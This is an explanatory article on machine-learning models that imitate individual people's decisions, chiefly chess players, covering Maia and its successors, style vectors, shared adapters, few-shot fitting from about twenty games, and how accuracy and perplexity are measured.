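# Models that imitate a specific person's decisions: how they learn from few examples, how accurate they are, and the risk of impersonation

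## What is a model of one particular person?

A mimetic model is a machine-learning model that learns from one person's recorded behaviour and then imitates what that person would do in new situations. Researchers have built such models of chess players, e-sports players and writers, and have begun to model how individual doctors make diagnoses. Most of the careful measurement has been done in chess.

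In an invented online chess game, a club player named Anna has White, and three moves look sensible. She can castle, put a rook on an open file, or push the pawn at the edge of the board towards Black's king. A strong chess engine, a program that searches for the move most likely to win, plays the rook move because it eventually wins a pawn. A model of average players at Anna's level castles, since most of them would. A model of Anna pushes the pawn, because in her past games she has usually attacked early.

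Engines and models of human players do choose different moves this often in real games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared the engine Stockfish with Maia, the paper's model of ordinary players. The strongest version of Stockfish tested chose the same move as Maia in 42 to 46% of positions. Anna differs much less from average players, and that difference is harder to measure.

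### The definition and its neighbours

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that later work uses. A mimetic model represents a specific individual, whereas most models of behaviour describe people in the aggregate. It is also generative, meaning that it produces new behaviour, and interactive, meaning that it responds to other people or to a changing environment. The model of Anna meets all three conditions, because anyone can show it a new position, get a move, reply, and get another.

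The definition involves four roles. Suppose a company builds a model of Anna from her public games, and a rival player rents it to practise before a tournament. Anna is the target, the company is the creator, and the rival is both the operator, who uses the model, and the interactor, who deals with it. If someone lets a model of themselves answer their e-mail, they are both target and operator, and the people who write to them are the interactors. Most of the ethical questions depend on who holds which role and on the model's fidelity, which is how closely its behaviour matches the target's.

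A recommender system also learns from one person's record, but it predicts which films Anna will like and offers them to her rather than acting in her place. A personalised assistant learns about Anna in order to respond well to her, whereas a mimetic model of Anna responds to other people as she would. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call the two tasks mirror images. A deepfake video can show Anna doing something she never did, but its maker usually fixes the content in advance, and the video cannot answer questions. These categories overlap, since a deepfake that could respond to its viewer would be a kind of mimetic model, and a mimetic model could write a deepfake's script. The closest offline equivalent is probably a power of attorney, under which one person makes decisions meant to reflect what another would want.

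### How a model learns from what people did

The model of average players and the model of Anna are both trained by behavioural cloning. Each training example pairs a situation with the action a human took in it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives the recorded actions a high probability, even when those actions were blunders.

Behavioural cloning on many people's games produces a population model, which describes people in general or people at one skill level. This model can serve as a base model, the starting point for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned Maia separately for each of 400 players. The resulting models predicted the players' moves four to five percentage points better on average than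 the best-fitting version of Maia did. However, this method requires a whole network for each player and thousands of games from each.

An approach that takes less computation freezes the shared model's weights and learns only a style vector for each person, a short list of numbers that enters the model along with the position and tilts its predictions towards that person's habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 numbers per player, and *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses 32. Having so few numbers to learn makes few-shot learning possible, which means fitting a new person from little data by relying on what the model already learned from many others.

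### Measuring the match

The standard score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the human played. Write $P(a \mid s_i)$ for the probability that the model gives to move $a$ in position $s_i$, and $a_i$ for the move the person actually made. Over $N$ positions,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a P(a \mid s_i) = a_i\right]$$

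where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Perplexity takes account of how much probability the model gave to the real move, whether or not that move came first:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(a_i \mid s_i)\right)$$

Lower is better. Here are three invented positions from Anna's games.

| Position | Probability of Anna's move, population model | Probability of Anna's move, model of Anna | First choice of either model? |
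|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes, of both |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | No |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | No |

Both models match one move in three, an accuracy of 33%. The population model's probabilities multiply to 0.008, or 1/125, and the cube root of 125 gives a perplexity of 5. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely moves. For the model of Anna, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, so it predicts her moves better even though its accuracy is the same.

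Something like this happens with real players. Carlson found that for very strong players, those rated above 2500, adding style vectors lowered the average negative log-probability (the quantity inside the exponential) only from 1.070 to 1.066, while accuracy stayed at 62.8%. Carlson describes style as "a preference among reasonable moves". At that level, cases like Anna's pawn push, where the personal model's first choice is a different move, must be fairly rare.

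Perplexities from different papers are not always comparable. Perplexity cannot fall below 1 under the formula above, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues report 0.92 for their personal models in the opening, so they are presumably giving the average logarithm instead.

Even a good model's accuracy will fall well short of 100%, because people are inconsistent. Tang and colleagues point out that the same player facing the same position twice won't always make the same move. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) object that scoring by accuracy marks a model down for this variation, so they compare the overall distribution of the model's moves with the player's instead. By that measure, models of sixteen leading twentieth-century players came closer to their targets when they also searched ahead, even though accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%.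 A model that misses about three moves in four is hard to accept as the better likeness, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues concede that their method may have smoothed away some of the differences. Researchers still usually evaluate models by accuracy and perplexity.

### Why chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because programs had overtaken the best humans by 2005, so the machine's own limits would not get in the way, and because people of every skill level had left a detailed record of their decisions. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone. The free platform Lichess publishes its games, with moves, clock times and ratings. A rating is a number that tracks a player's results; someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

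The actions in chess are also exact. Hanna (2026) chose chess for *Amadeus*, which pits models of eight named grandmasters against each other, partly because every move is discrete and fully visible, the rules are fixed, and there is little room to dispute what happened, unlike in a conversation. This simplicity limits what chess can prove about other domains, because a chess model picks from a short list of legal moves and nearly everything relevant to the choice is on the board.

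Chess is useful here because people don't always play the best move. If they did, an engine would be a good model of everybody. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well engines predict human moves, using fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Limiting the depth is the usual way to make an engine beatable, but it did not make Stockfish play more like a weak human. The stronger versions were better predictors for players of almost every level, including weak ones. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched 46% at best, and any given version did about equally well on weak and strong players.

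### Maia and Maia-2

Maia reuses Leela's design but learns from human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into nine bands by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each. They tested the networks on roughly 500,000 positions per band. They left out each player's first five moves, which are often memorised, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

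The listed versions of Maia reached peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9%, and each did best on players at or near the level it was trained on. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this matched the best result of any other engine at any level. Maia predicts the move that seems most natural in the position, without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added search, accuracy dropped by five to ten percentage points.

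Nothing keeps the predictions of nine separate networks consistent, so they may imply that players handle a position correctly at one level, blunder at the next, and recover at the one after. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes in the position and two lists of numbers, one for the mover's rating band and one for the opponent's. Averaged over three skill groups, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of moves, against 51.39% for the best single version of Maia, and perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07. Its predictions are also more coherent, with the probability of the correct move rising steadily with rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

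Maia-2 became the base for much of the work on individuals because if a list of numbers can represent everyone in a rating band, another list can represent one person. Sogliuzzo and colleagues froze Maia-2, gave each of their sixteen players a copy of Maia-2's list for the top rating band, and trained only that copy on the player's games. Accuracy on the moves of Alexander Alekhine, a former world champion, rose from 45.8% to 47.2%. The average gain was half a percentage point, before they added any search.

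*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer population model, Maia-3, with a published accuracy of 57.1% on a different set of positions. Carlson ran Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same moves by players rated 1500 to 1800. The larger version of Maia-3 matched 55.1% of the moves, and Maia-2 matched 51.3%. The moves came from "rapid" games, which Maia-2 had trained on and Maia-3 had not, so the comparison if anything favours Maia-2.

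In Carlson's own system, the population model Maia-3 proposes sixteen likely moves, the engine Stockfish scores them, and a small network re-ranks them with the player's style vector as an extra input. For players rated above 3000, accuracy was 61.1% with Maia-3 alone, 68.2% with the system before the style vector was added, and 68.4% with the vector, so very little of the improvement came from knowing which player it was. A model of the very best players' instincts misses the calculation they do.

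### Twenty games, eight hundred decisions

Papers on individual models often count their data in games, but the models learn from decisions, and each game contains dozens of them. Counting games therefore makes the data look scarcer than they are. Tang and colleagues equate twenty games with about 800 positions in which the person being imitated had to choose a move, and 500 games with about 20,000. Earlier fine-tuning needed 5,000 games, or about 200,000 decisions. Tang and colleagues estimate that a typical person would take 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games. At the same pace, twenty games take about four hours.

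When a model is reported to imitate someone from twenty examples, each example is a whole game, so the model has about 800 choices from which to fit 128 numbers. Those choices amount to fewer than 800 independent pieces of evidence, because moves from one game share an opening, an opponent and often a plan. Some moves, such as an obvious recapture, also reveal little about the person because nearly anyone would play them.

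A few dozen conversations can likewise contain hundreds of replies, each made up of many word choices. When Tang and colleagues tried their method on authors, they used 1,000 to 3,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) per author, which is a few pages of prose. A few dozen single choices provide far less data. In Carlson's tests on new players, a style vector fitted to someone's first ten moves made the predictions worse, and it took about sixty moves for them to become as accurate as they were without the vector.

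## How can a short list of numbers hold a person's style?

The first accurate models of individual chess players used a whole network for each player instead of a short list of numbers. A population model is accurate because it pools many people's games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who built the individual models, hypothesized that one person's habits would be too weak a signal to improve much on a good model of players at the same level.

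### One network per player

The researchers chose 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games and had average ratings between 1000 and 2000. For each player, they fine-tuned a copy of Maia on 80% of that player's games. They tried freezing some of the network's layers, the successive stages that turn a position into a prediction, but this only lowered accuracy, so the final method let every weight change. Starting from random weights was clearly worse, which means the personal networks still relied on what Maia had learned from other people. Starting from different versions of Maia, of which there were nine, made little difference, and they used the 1900 version for everyone.

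They compared each personal network with the "nearest Maia", the version trained on the players closest in rating to the target. This baseline is demanding because it already accounts for the player's strength. They also trained networks for smaller groups of players with shorter records. The accuracies below leave out each player's first five moves.

| Games the player had played | Nearest Maia | Personal network | Difference (points) |
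|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The nearest Maia does about equally well in every row because it learns nothing about the individual. The personal network improves steadily with more data. The training sets differed less in size than the row labels suggest, with a median of 1,176 games in the first group and 13,116 in the last.

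Training on 1,000 of the player's own games made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance details of its training examples along with the pattern. If Anna once gave away a bishop because her phone rang, a network in which every weight can change can memorise that blunder, and it may then predict similar blunders in positions where she would never make them. Each such adjustment also disrupts something useful that Maia had learned about players in general.

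This explanation is plausible because training repeated the first group's positions many more times. Training ran for 30,000 steps of about 250 positions each. Assuming about 40 decisions per game, that is enough to go through each position from a typical player in the first group about 160 times, compared with about 14 times for a player in the last group. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also tuned their settings on players with at least 10,000 games, so shorter or gentler training might have done less damage.

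Where the method worked, the personal networks did more than memorise openings. By the fifteenth move, only about 0.02% of test positions had appeared in the training data, but the networks predicted moves more accurately than Maia throughout the game. They did so for moves of every quality, from the best move to serious blunders. Early attempts to model grandmasters did not produce comparable gains.

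The main drawback is that training time and storage grow with every player added. Each network took 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and each player needs a complete set of weights. The networks also don't share what they learn, so if Anna and a hundred other players all like to attack early, each of their networks has to learn this separately. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggested pooling data across players as the next step.

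### Changing a network without retraining it

Developers of language models had run into the storage problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and fully fine-tuning it for each use adds another 350-gigabyte copy. In *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them, now called an adapter.

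A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W_0$, and passes on the result $h$. LoRA adds a second term:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

$W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The table $A$ reduces $x$ to a few numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the layer's output. The rank, written $r$, is how many numbers $A$ produces. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. An adapter of rank 16 for the same layer needs 16,000 numbers in $A$ and 16,000 in $B$, or 3.2% as many. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted network behaves exactly like the original before training.

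This works only if the change that a new task requires is much simpler than the network itself. Hu and colleagues guessed that it usually is, and their experiments supported this. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough for layers 12,288 numbers wide. With rank 4, the stored file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 can share one copy of the original, so together they take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35,000 for a hundred full copies.

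Giving each chess player an adapter would solve the storage problem in the same way. But each adapter would be trained only on one person's games, and tens of thousands of numbers per layer is a lot to fit from a short record. A single adapter shared by all players would have plenty of data, but it would predict the same moves for Anna as for anyone else in the same position.

### A shared stock of adapters

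*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a compromise between these. All players share a set of adapters, and each player has their own recipe for mixing them. The technique comes from *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022), which used it to adapt a language model to many tasks at once. Omi and colleagues treat each person as a task.

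The researchers first trained a base model on 244 million blitz games by 47,864 Lichess players. The model follows Maia's design but is deeper and wider, with 15.7 million weights. They then froze its weights and attached 32 adapters of rank 16 to each of 24 layers, which added 5 million weights. They gave each player a row of scores, one for each adapter, and trained the adapters and scores together on all the players' games.

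A function called softmax turns a player's scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into mixing weights that are all positive and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The player's own adapter is then the weighted average of the shared ones:

$$A = \sum_i \alpha_i A^{(i)}, \qquad B = \sum_i \alpha_i B^{(i)}$$

Suppose there are only three adapters and Anna's scores are (2, 0, 0). Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the three exponentials add up to about 9.39, and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Anna's version of the layer uses mostly the first adapter with a little of the other two. A player with scores (0, 0, 0) would get a third of each. Only the differences between scores matter, so (5, 3, 3) would give the same mixture as (2, 0, 0).

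With a single set of weights, a player has to use the same mix of adapters in every part of a layer. Omi and colleagues therefore divide each adapter into eight blocks, called heads, and give every player a separate set of scores for each block. In the toy case, Anna could use mostly the first adapter in one block and mostly the third in another. With 32 adapters and 8 heads, each player has 32 × 8 = 256 scores, which make up the style vector.

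Omi and colleagues used the same 256 numbers in all 24 layers to make the vectors easier to interpret, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing* reports that, in earlier work on language tasks, learning separate scores for each layer worked better than sharing one set.

A list this short can represent a player because the model's knowledge of chess is stored elsewhere, in the 15.7 million weights of the base and the 5 million of the adapters. The vector only specifies how to mix the adapters, much as a paint code gives the amounts of a few standard pigments, so it is useless without the base and adapters. If no mixture of the adapters produces Anna's habits, her vector will represent her poorly no matter how many games she supplies.

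The vectors for all 47,864 players contain about 12 million numbers in total, fewer than the base model has weights. Storing a separate copy of the base model for each player would take about 750 billion.

To add a new player, Omi and colleagues create a new row of random scores, freeze everything else, and train that row on the player's games, using 100 games in most of their tests. Tang and colleagues start from the vectors of similar players instead of random numbers. Training only the scores is almost as accurate as training the adapters too. On a standard collection of language tasks, *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* reports an average accuracy of 68.3% for the scores alone and 69.1% for both. A single adapter, trained on all the earlier tasks and then fine-tuned on each new one, reached 66.0%.

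Mixing adapters is one of several ways to use a style vector. Hanna tries two others on a frozen model that normally takes the mover's rating as an input. The first, adapted from Sogliuzzo and colleagues, replaces the numbers that represent the rating with numbers learned for the player. The second leaves the model's input unchanged and adjusts the score of each candidate move, using one vector for the player and another for the move in its position, so that a player's style is represented as a preference for some kinds of move over others.

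### How much the vectors improve prediction

For the 47,864 chess players, the base model matched 54.4% of moves on average, and the model with style vectors matched 59.0%. Averages for individual players ranged from 45% to 69%, so some people are more predictable than others. The base model had trained on games by the same players, but its input didn't identify who was moving. The 4.6-point gain therefore combines the effect of knowing the player with any effect of the 5 million extra weights, and the comparison does not separate the two.

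These figures look better than those for the separate networks of 2022, but 59.0% against 58.0% doesn't show that style vectors are the better method, because the players are different and the base model is larger. Including opening moves, which are easier to predict, would also raise the figures, but probably neither set includes them. The 2022 figures leave them out. Omi and colleagues say only that they use the original Maia's evaluation criteria, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also left out the opening, so the newer figures probably exclude it too.

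Omi and colleagues also compared the two methods directly and found that the accuracy of style vectors was within 1% of that of separately fine-tuned networks over a wide range of game counts. They acknowledge that fine-tuning a whole network generally works better if computing time is not a constraint. A separate network took about 20 minutes per player on an A100, a graphics processor used in data centres, while the shared method took 12 to 13 seconds, which is nearly a hundred times faster. At that rate, separate networks for all 47,864 players would take about 16,000 hours, or 22 months, whereas the shared method took seven days.

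Some of the 4.6 points may reflect strength more than style. Omi and colleagues describe the base model's input as an image of the board, with no rating, so a vector that encoded only a player's approximate rating would improve the predictions. The tuning experiments of McIlroy-Young and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much ratings help. For players with at least 10,000 games, the nearest Maia beat the 1500 version by 0.8 to 1.6 points. If ratings help the newer base model about as much, strength accounts for less than half of the gain.

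The second game that Omi and colleagues tested, Rocket League, is a video game very different from chess. Players drive cars around an arena and try to knock a ball into a goal, and the tests used one-against-one matches. The model receives the position and motion of both cars and the ball ten times a second, and it predicts eight controls, such as throttle, steering and jump. The controls have 1,944 possible combinations, and a prediction counts as correct only if all eight are right. The base model has 87.7 million weights. Its stock of 16 adapters with 64 heads gives each player 1,024 scores, four times as many as in chess.

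For 2,000 players with 100 games each, the vectors raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%, and accuracy for individual players ranged from 44% to 72%. Random guessing would score 0.05%, but it is easy to beat because a driver who is accelerating at one moment is probably still accelerating a tenth of a second later. The gain over the base model is more informative. Some of the actions in the data are estimates, because the replay files lacked the controls that players use in mid-air. Omi and colleagues reconstructed these from the car's motion and acknowledge that the reconstruction is imperfect.

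The smaller gain in Rocket League doesn't necessarily mean that its players have less individual style than chess players. The chess vectors could draw on a median of about 3,500 games per player, and a percentage point isn't equivalent across the two games because they divide behaviour into such different units.

### Averaging, interpolating and steering players

Better predictions show that the 256 numbers contain useful information about a player, but not whether the numbers are arranged in a sensible way. Similar players could, in principle, have completely different vectors, just as neighbours can have completely different telephone numbers. If the arrangement is sensible, arithmetic on the vectors should have predictable effects on play.

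At a minimum, a person's vector should come out roughly the same when it is fitted to different sets of their games. Omi and colleagues split the games of 50 players into separate subsets, 50 per player in chess and 20 in Rocket League, and fitted a vector to each subset. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players, so they can also be used to identify people.

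Averaging two players' vectors is a stricter test. Suppose Anna's scores are (2, 0, 0) and another player's are (0, 2, 0). The average is (1, 1, 0), which softmax turns into mixing weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Averaging the two players' mixing weights directly would give 0.45, 0.45 and 0.11. The network then processes the result through many more layers, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee that an averaged vector will produce play halfway between the two.

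Omi and colleagues tested this by merging two players' games and fitting a new vector to the combined set, as if one person had played them all. The new vector was very similar to the average of the two players' own vectors and much less similar to those of other players. This held for many pairs, in both chess and Rocket League.

To see whether the averaged player also behaved like a mixture, they needed a description of style that didn't depend on the vectors. They used hand-written formulas from Stockfish that score features of a position, such as how exposed a king is to attack ("king danger") or how well a player is using a pair of bishops. The change in a score after a move gives an idea of how much the player cares about that feature. For one pair of players, they ran the averaged vector through 4,096 games, and its scores fell between those of the two originals. This is a single example,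 so the comparison of vectors across many pairs is better evidence.

Interpolation moves gradually from one player to another. If $u_w$ is the vector of a weaker player and $u_s$ that of a stronger one, the player in between is

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_w + \lambda\,u_s$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Omi and colleagues did this for 100 pairs of chess players. At each value of $\lambda$ they simulated 1,000 games between the interpolated player and the stronger one. The interpolated player's win rate rose in a roughly straight line until it was winning about half the games. The end of the line is no surprise, since at $\lambda = 1$ the two players are the same model. The steady rise on the way there is more telling, because a badly arranged set of vectors could easily have produced nonsense in the middle. It also means that an operator could set the model's playing strength to any level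 between the two players.

Steering changes one feature of a player's style while trying to keep the rest. To make players more inclined towards king danger, Omi and colleagues first found players whose models scored more than two standard deviations above average on it. They averaged those players' vectors and subtracted the average vector of the whole population:

$$\Delta = \text{average}(\text{players high in king danger}) - \text{average}(\text{all players})$$

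Adding $\Delta$ to anyone's vector should shift their play in that direction. In the toy case, if $\Delta$ were (1, 0, 0), Anna's scores would change from (2, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0), and the weight on the first adapter would rise from 0.79 to 0.91.

They calculated one such direction for king danger and another for the bishop pair, and added each to the vectors of 2,000 randomly chosen players. Each addition increased the intended feature, with what they describe as a "modest impact on other attributes". The same direction had a similar effect on players whose starting vectors were very different, which is the best evidence that the vectors are arranged in a meaningful way.

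However, the test used the same Stockfish formulas to pick the example players and to score the result. It can show that a steered model of Anna scores higher on king danger, but not that the model plays as the real Anna would if she decided to attack more, because there are no games in which she did that to compare it with. Unless someone persuades real players to change their style on purpose, a steered model of Anna is a new character based on her and can't be called a prediction of her.

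Omi and colleagues did not try interpolation or steering in Rocket League because simulating matches required too many resources and the game has no standard formulas for describing style. They did apply steering to an image generator, using vectors for 10,177 celebrities, and produced sample pictures in which a face gained black hair or a smile, or lost its beard. The pictures suggest that the arithmetic works outside games, but changing a face's appearance is little evidence that one can steer a person's decisions in general.

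These experiments also don't show that any single number in the vector means something, because Omi and colleagues tested only whole vectors. They call the adapters "latent skills", which suggests that one might handle attacks and another endgames. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* found that, on language tasks, averaging all the adapters into one before fine-tuning worked about as well as choosing a mixture for each task, which is a reason to doubt that interpretation. The paper concludes that the benefit came mainly from the earlier joint training, in which separate scores kept the tasks from interfering with one another, rather than from recombining distinct skills.

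The chess vectors are still needed despite that result, because the averaged adapter was fine-tuned on each new task, whereas a new chess player's adapters stay frozen, so only the row of scores distinguishes Anna's model from anyone else's. The way the adapters combine is another reason not to read them as separate skills. The method averages the $A$ tables and the $B$ tables separately, then multiplies the results. In the toy case, the product of the first adapter's own $A$ and $B$ has a weight of only about 0.62 (0.79 squared), and most of the remaining weight goes to products of one adapter's $A$ and another's $B$.

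### Separating style from strength

In the interpolation experiment, moving along the line between two players' vectors changes how often the model wins, which confirms that the vectors contain playing strength. They had to contain it because the base model receives no rating. Carlson designed a system to avoid this, using a base model, Maia-3, that takes both players' ratings as inputs. This leaves the 32 numbers for each player freer to represent preferences among moves.

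To check whether this worked, Carlson used a linear formula to predict players' average ratings from their vectors. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the formula explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. It was 0.12 for players rated 1000 to 2500 and 0.16 for those above 2500, so the vectors predicted strength only weakly. $R^2$ rose to 0.48 when Carlson began fitting each newcomer's vector from the average vector of players in the same rating band.

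The vector improves predictions much less when the model is also given the player's rating. For players rated 1000 to 2500, using a player's own vector instead of a generic one lowered the average negative log-probability of their moves by 1.10%. The improvement was 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and only 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500, presumably because weaker players see more moves as reasonable. Above 2500, only 61.5% of players were easier to predict with their own vector than with the generic one.

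A club player's habits clearly involve more than their rating, and Carlson's 32 numbers probably capture only part of them. The separate networks of 2022 beat a baseline matched for rating by four to five points, on players in the same rating range as most of Carlson's club players. Carlson's vectors are an eighth of the length of Omi and colleagues', and they feed into a small network that re-ranks Maia-3's suggestions, so they can change its predictions less. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that almost everything in Omi and colleagues' vectors is strength.

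Carlson's results for players rated above 2500 also indicate where in a game this kind of style appears. The vectors helped most in the opening, improving predictions by 1.35% over roughly the first five moves by each side. They improved predictions by 0.76% for castling and 0.64% for quiet pawn moves, but by only 0.18% for checks, where the position leaves less room for personal preference. With more than a minute left on the clock, a player's own vector improved predictions by 0.6%, but with under ten seconds left it made them 0.3% worse.

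## How can twenty games be enough?

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, the shortest record that helped the personal networks of 2022. Maia4All, a method that Tang and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, works with shorter records. It first learns how individual players differ, using data from 1,100 people with long records, and then fits a style vector to about twenty of a player's games, or 800 decisions.

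### Learning from prototype players

Maia4All starts from Maia-2, which represents skill with 11 lists of 128 numbers each: one for players rated below 1100, one for each of the nine 100-point bands up to 2000, and one for everyone above that. Tang and colleagues tried the obvious way to model a player like Anna, which is to copy the list for her rating band and adjust the copy until it predicts her moves better. Accuracy on new players rose only from 51.46% to 51.89% with twenty games each, and to 51.99% with 2,500 games. Sogliuzzo and colleagues gained about as little from almost the same procedure.

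Using 125 times as much data added only a tenth of a point, so a shortage of data can't be the main problem. Maia-2 had only received 11 different lists during training, so nothing in that training would have taught it to respond usefully to small differences between players in the same band.

Maia4All therefore starts by retraining Maia-2 on individuals. Tang and colleagues took the 100 most active blitz players of 2023 in each rating band, 1,100 in all, and called them prototypes. Each prototype gets their own vector, which begins as a copy of the vector for their band. Training then adjusts all 1,100 vectors and the network's shared weights together, using up to 100,000 positions per player. The network has to use the differences between the vectors to predict all these players' moves well, and this makes it more sensitive to any vector it receives later.

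Prototypes need long records, because a poorly learned vector would also distort the shared weights. Together, they need to cover the whole range of skill. When Tang and colleagues drew them from a single skill level, whether weak, middling or strong, predictions for newcomers got worse.

### Finding a newcomer's closest matches

Anna is not a prototype, so the retrained model has no vector for her. The second step trains a separate network to estimate which prototypes she resembles. For each move in a player's record, this matching network takes in the positions before and after the move. It turns each pair into a list of numbers, processes the lists together, and averages them into one summary of the player. A final layer then scores every prototype.

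Tang and colleagues trained the matching network on the prototypes' own games, where they already knew which prototype had played. Anna is not one of the prototypes, so the network's scores are used to measure how similar her play is to each prototype's. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and Anna's starting vector is the weighted average of the vectors of the most similar prototypes.

Suppose vectors contain only two numbers, and the two best-matching prototypes have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first prototype's vector is (0.8, −0.2) and the second's is (0.4, 0.6), Anna's vector starts at (0.7, 0.0).

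In the last step, the shared weights stay frozen and training adjusts only Anna's vector $e$. It looks for the vector that minimises

$$L(e) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(a_i \mid s_i;\ \phi', e)$$

where $\phi'$ stands for the shared weights after retraining and the other symbols are those of the perplexity formula. This is the average negative log-probability of her moves. The first step minimises the same quantity over all the prototypes' positions, but there training can change the shared weights as well.

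Matching and fitting use the same 800 decisions. Tang and colleagues put matching first because it is the easier task. The matching network only has to choose one person from a fixed list of 1,100, and every move in Anna's record is evidence for that choice, whereas a model that predicts her moves has to make a new choice in every position, including positions nobody has reached before. The matching network has also learned from the prototypes' long records which habits distinguish players, so it doesn't have to learn this from Anna's few games. A matching mistake also does little harm, because the second or third most similar prototype should still be a reasonable starting point.

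Adding prototypes makes a close match more likely but also makes the prototypes harder to tell apart. The matching network gradually became less accurate as Tang and colleagues raised the number of prototypes per rating band from 10 to 150, and they settled on 100.

### Why the starting point matters

Suppose Anna has reached ten positions in which she could push the edge pawn, and she pushed it in six of them. Her games alone suggest a rate of 0.60. But ten positions are too few to be sure of that rate, because someone who pushes the pawn half the time in the long run will often push it in six of ten positions.

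Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which pulls an estimate from a small sample towards a value that seemed likely beforehand. If a player made a choice $k$ times out of $n$, the value expected beforehand was $p_0$, and that expectation counts for as much as $m$ observations, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + m\,p_0}{n + m}$$

Suppose Anna pushed the pawn in 6 of 10 observations, and the expectation counts as much as 40 observations. If players in general push the pawn at a rate of 0.30, the estimate for Anna is (6 + 12)/50, or 0.36. If the prototypes most like her push it at a rate of 0.50, the estimate is (6 + 20)/50, or 0.52.

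If Anna's long-run rate is 0.50, the estimate based on prototypes is off by 0.02, the raw rate by 0.10, and the estimate based on the whole population by 0.14. Relying heavily on the wrong group would therefore be worse than using her games alone. With plenty of data, the choice of group hardly matters. If she had pushed the pawn in 500 positions out of 1,000, the two group-based estimates would be 0.49 and 0.50.

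This is only an analogy. Maia4All doesn't estimate a separate rate for each kind of move, and its loss function has no term that gives the prototypes a set weight, such as 40 observations. The starting vector matters because training moves away from it in small steps. When the record is short, many different vectors fit it about equally well, and training tends to end at one close to where it began.

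### What twenty games add

Tang and colleagues tested Maia4All on 110 players who were not prototypes, ten from each rating band. They fitted each player's vector to the beginning of the player's record, then predicted the player's moves in the last 2,048 positions they faced in 2023. As in the earlier studies, they left out the opening and moves made in time trouble. On these positions, the original Maia-2 matched 51.46% of moves and had a perplexity of 4.532.

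| Games per player | Original Maia-2 with a fitted vector | Retrained model, starting from rating | Retrained model, starting from prototypes | Perplexity, starting from prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.89% | 52.49% | 53.22% | 4.299 |
| 50 | 51.93% | 52.79% | 53.34% | 4.267 |
| 200 | 51.96% | 52.98% | 53.48% | 4.243 |
| 500 | 51.95% | 53.08% | 53.65% | 4.230 |
| 2,500 | 51.99% | 53.36% | 53.81% | 4.190 |

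With twenty games, the full method beats Maia-2 by 1.76 percentage points. Fitting a vector to the original Maia-2 adds 0.43 points, retraining on prototypes adds 0.60, and starting from similar prototypes adds the remaining 0.73. With 2,500 games, this last gain falls to 0.45 points, as expected from the shrinkage example.

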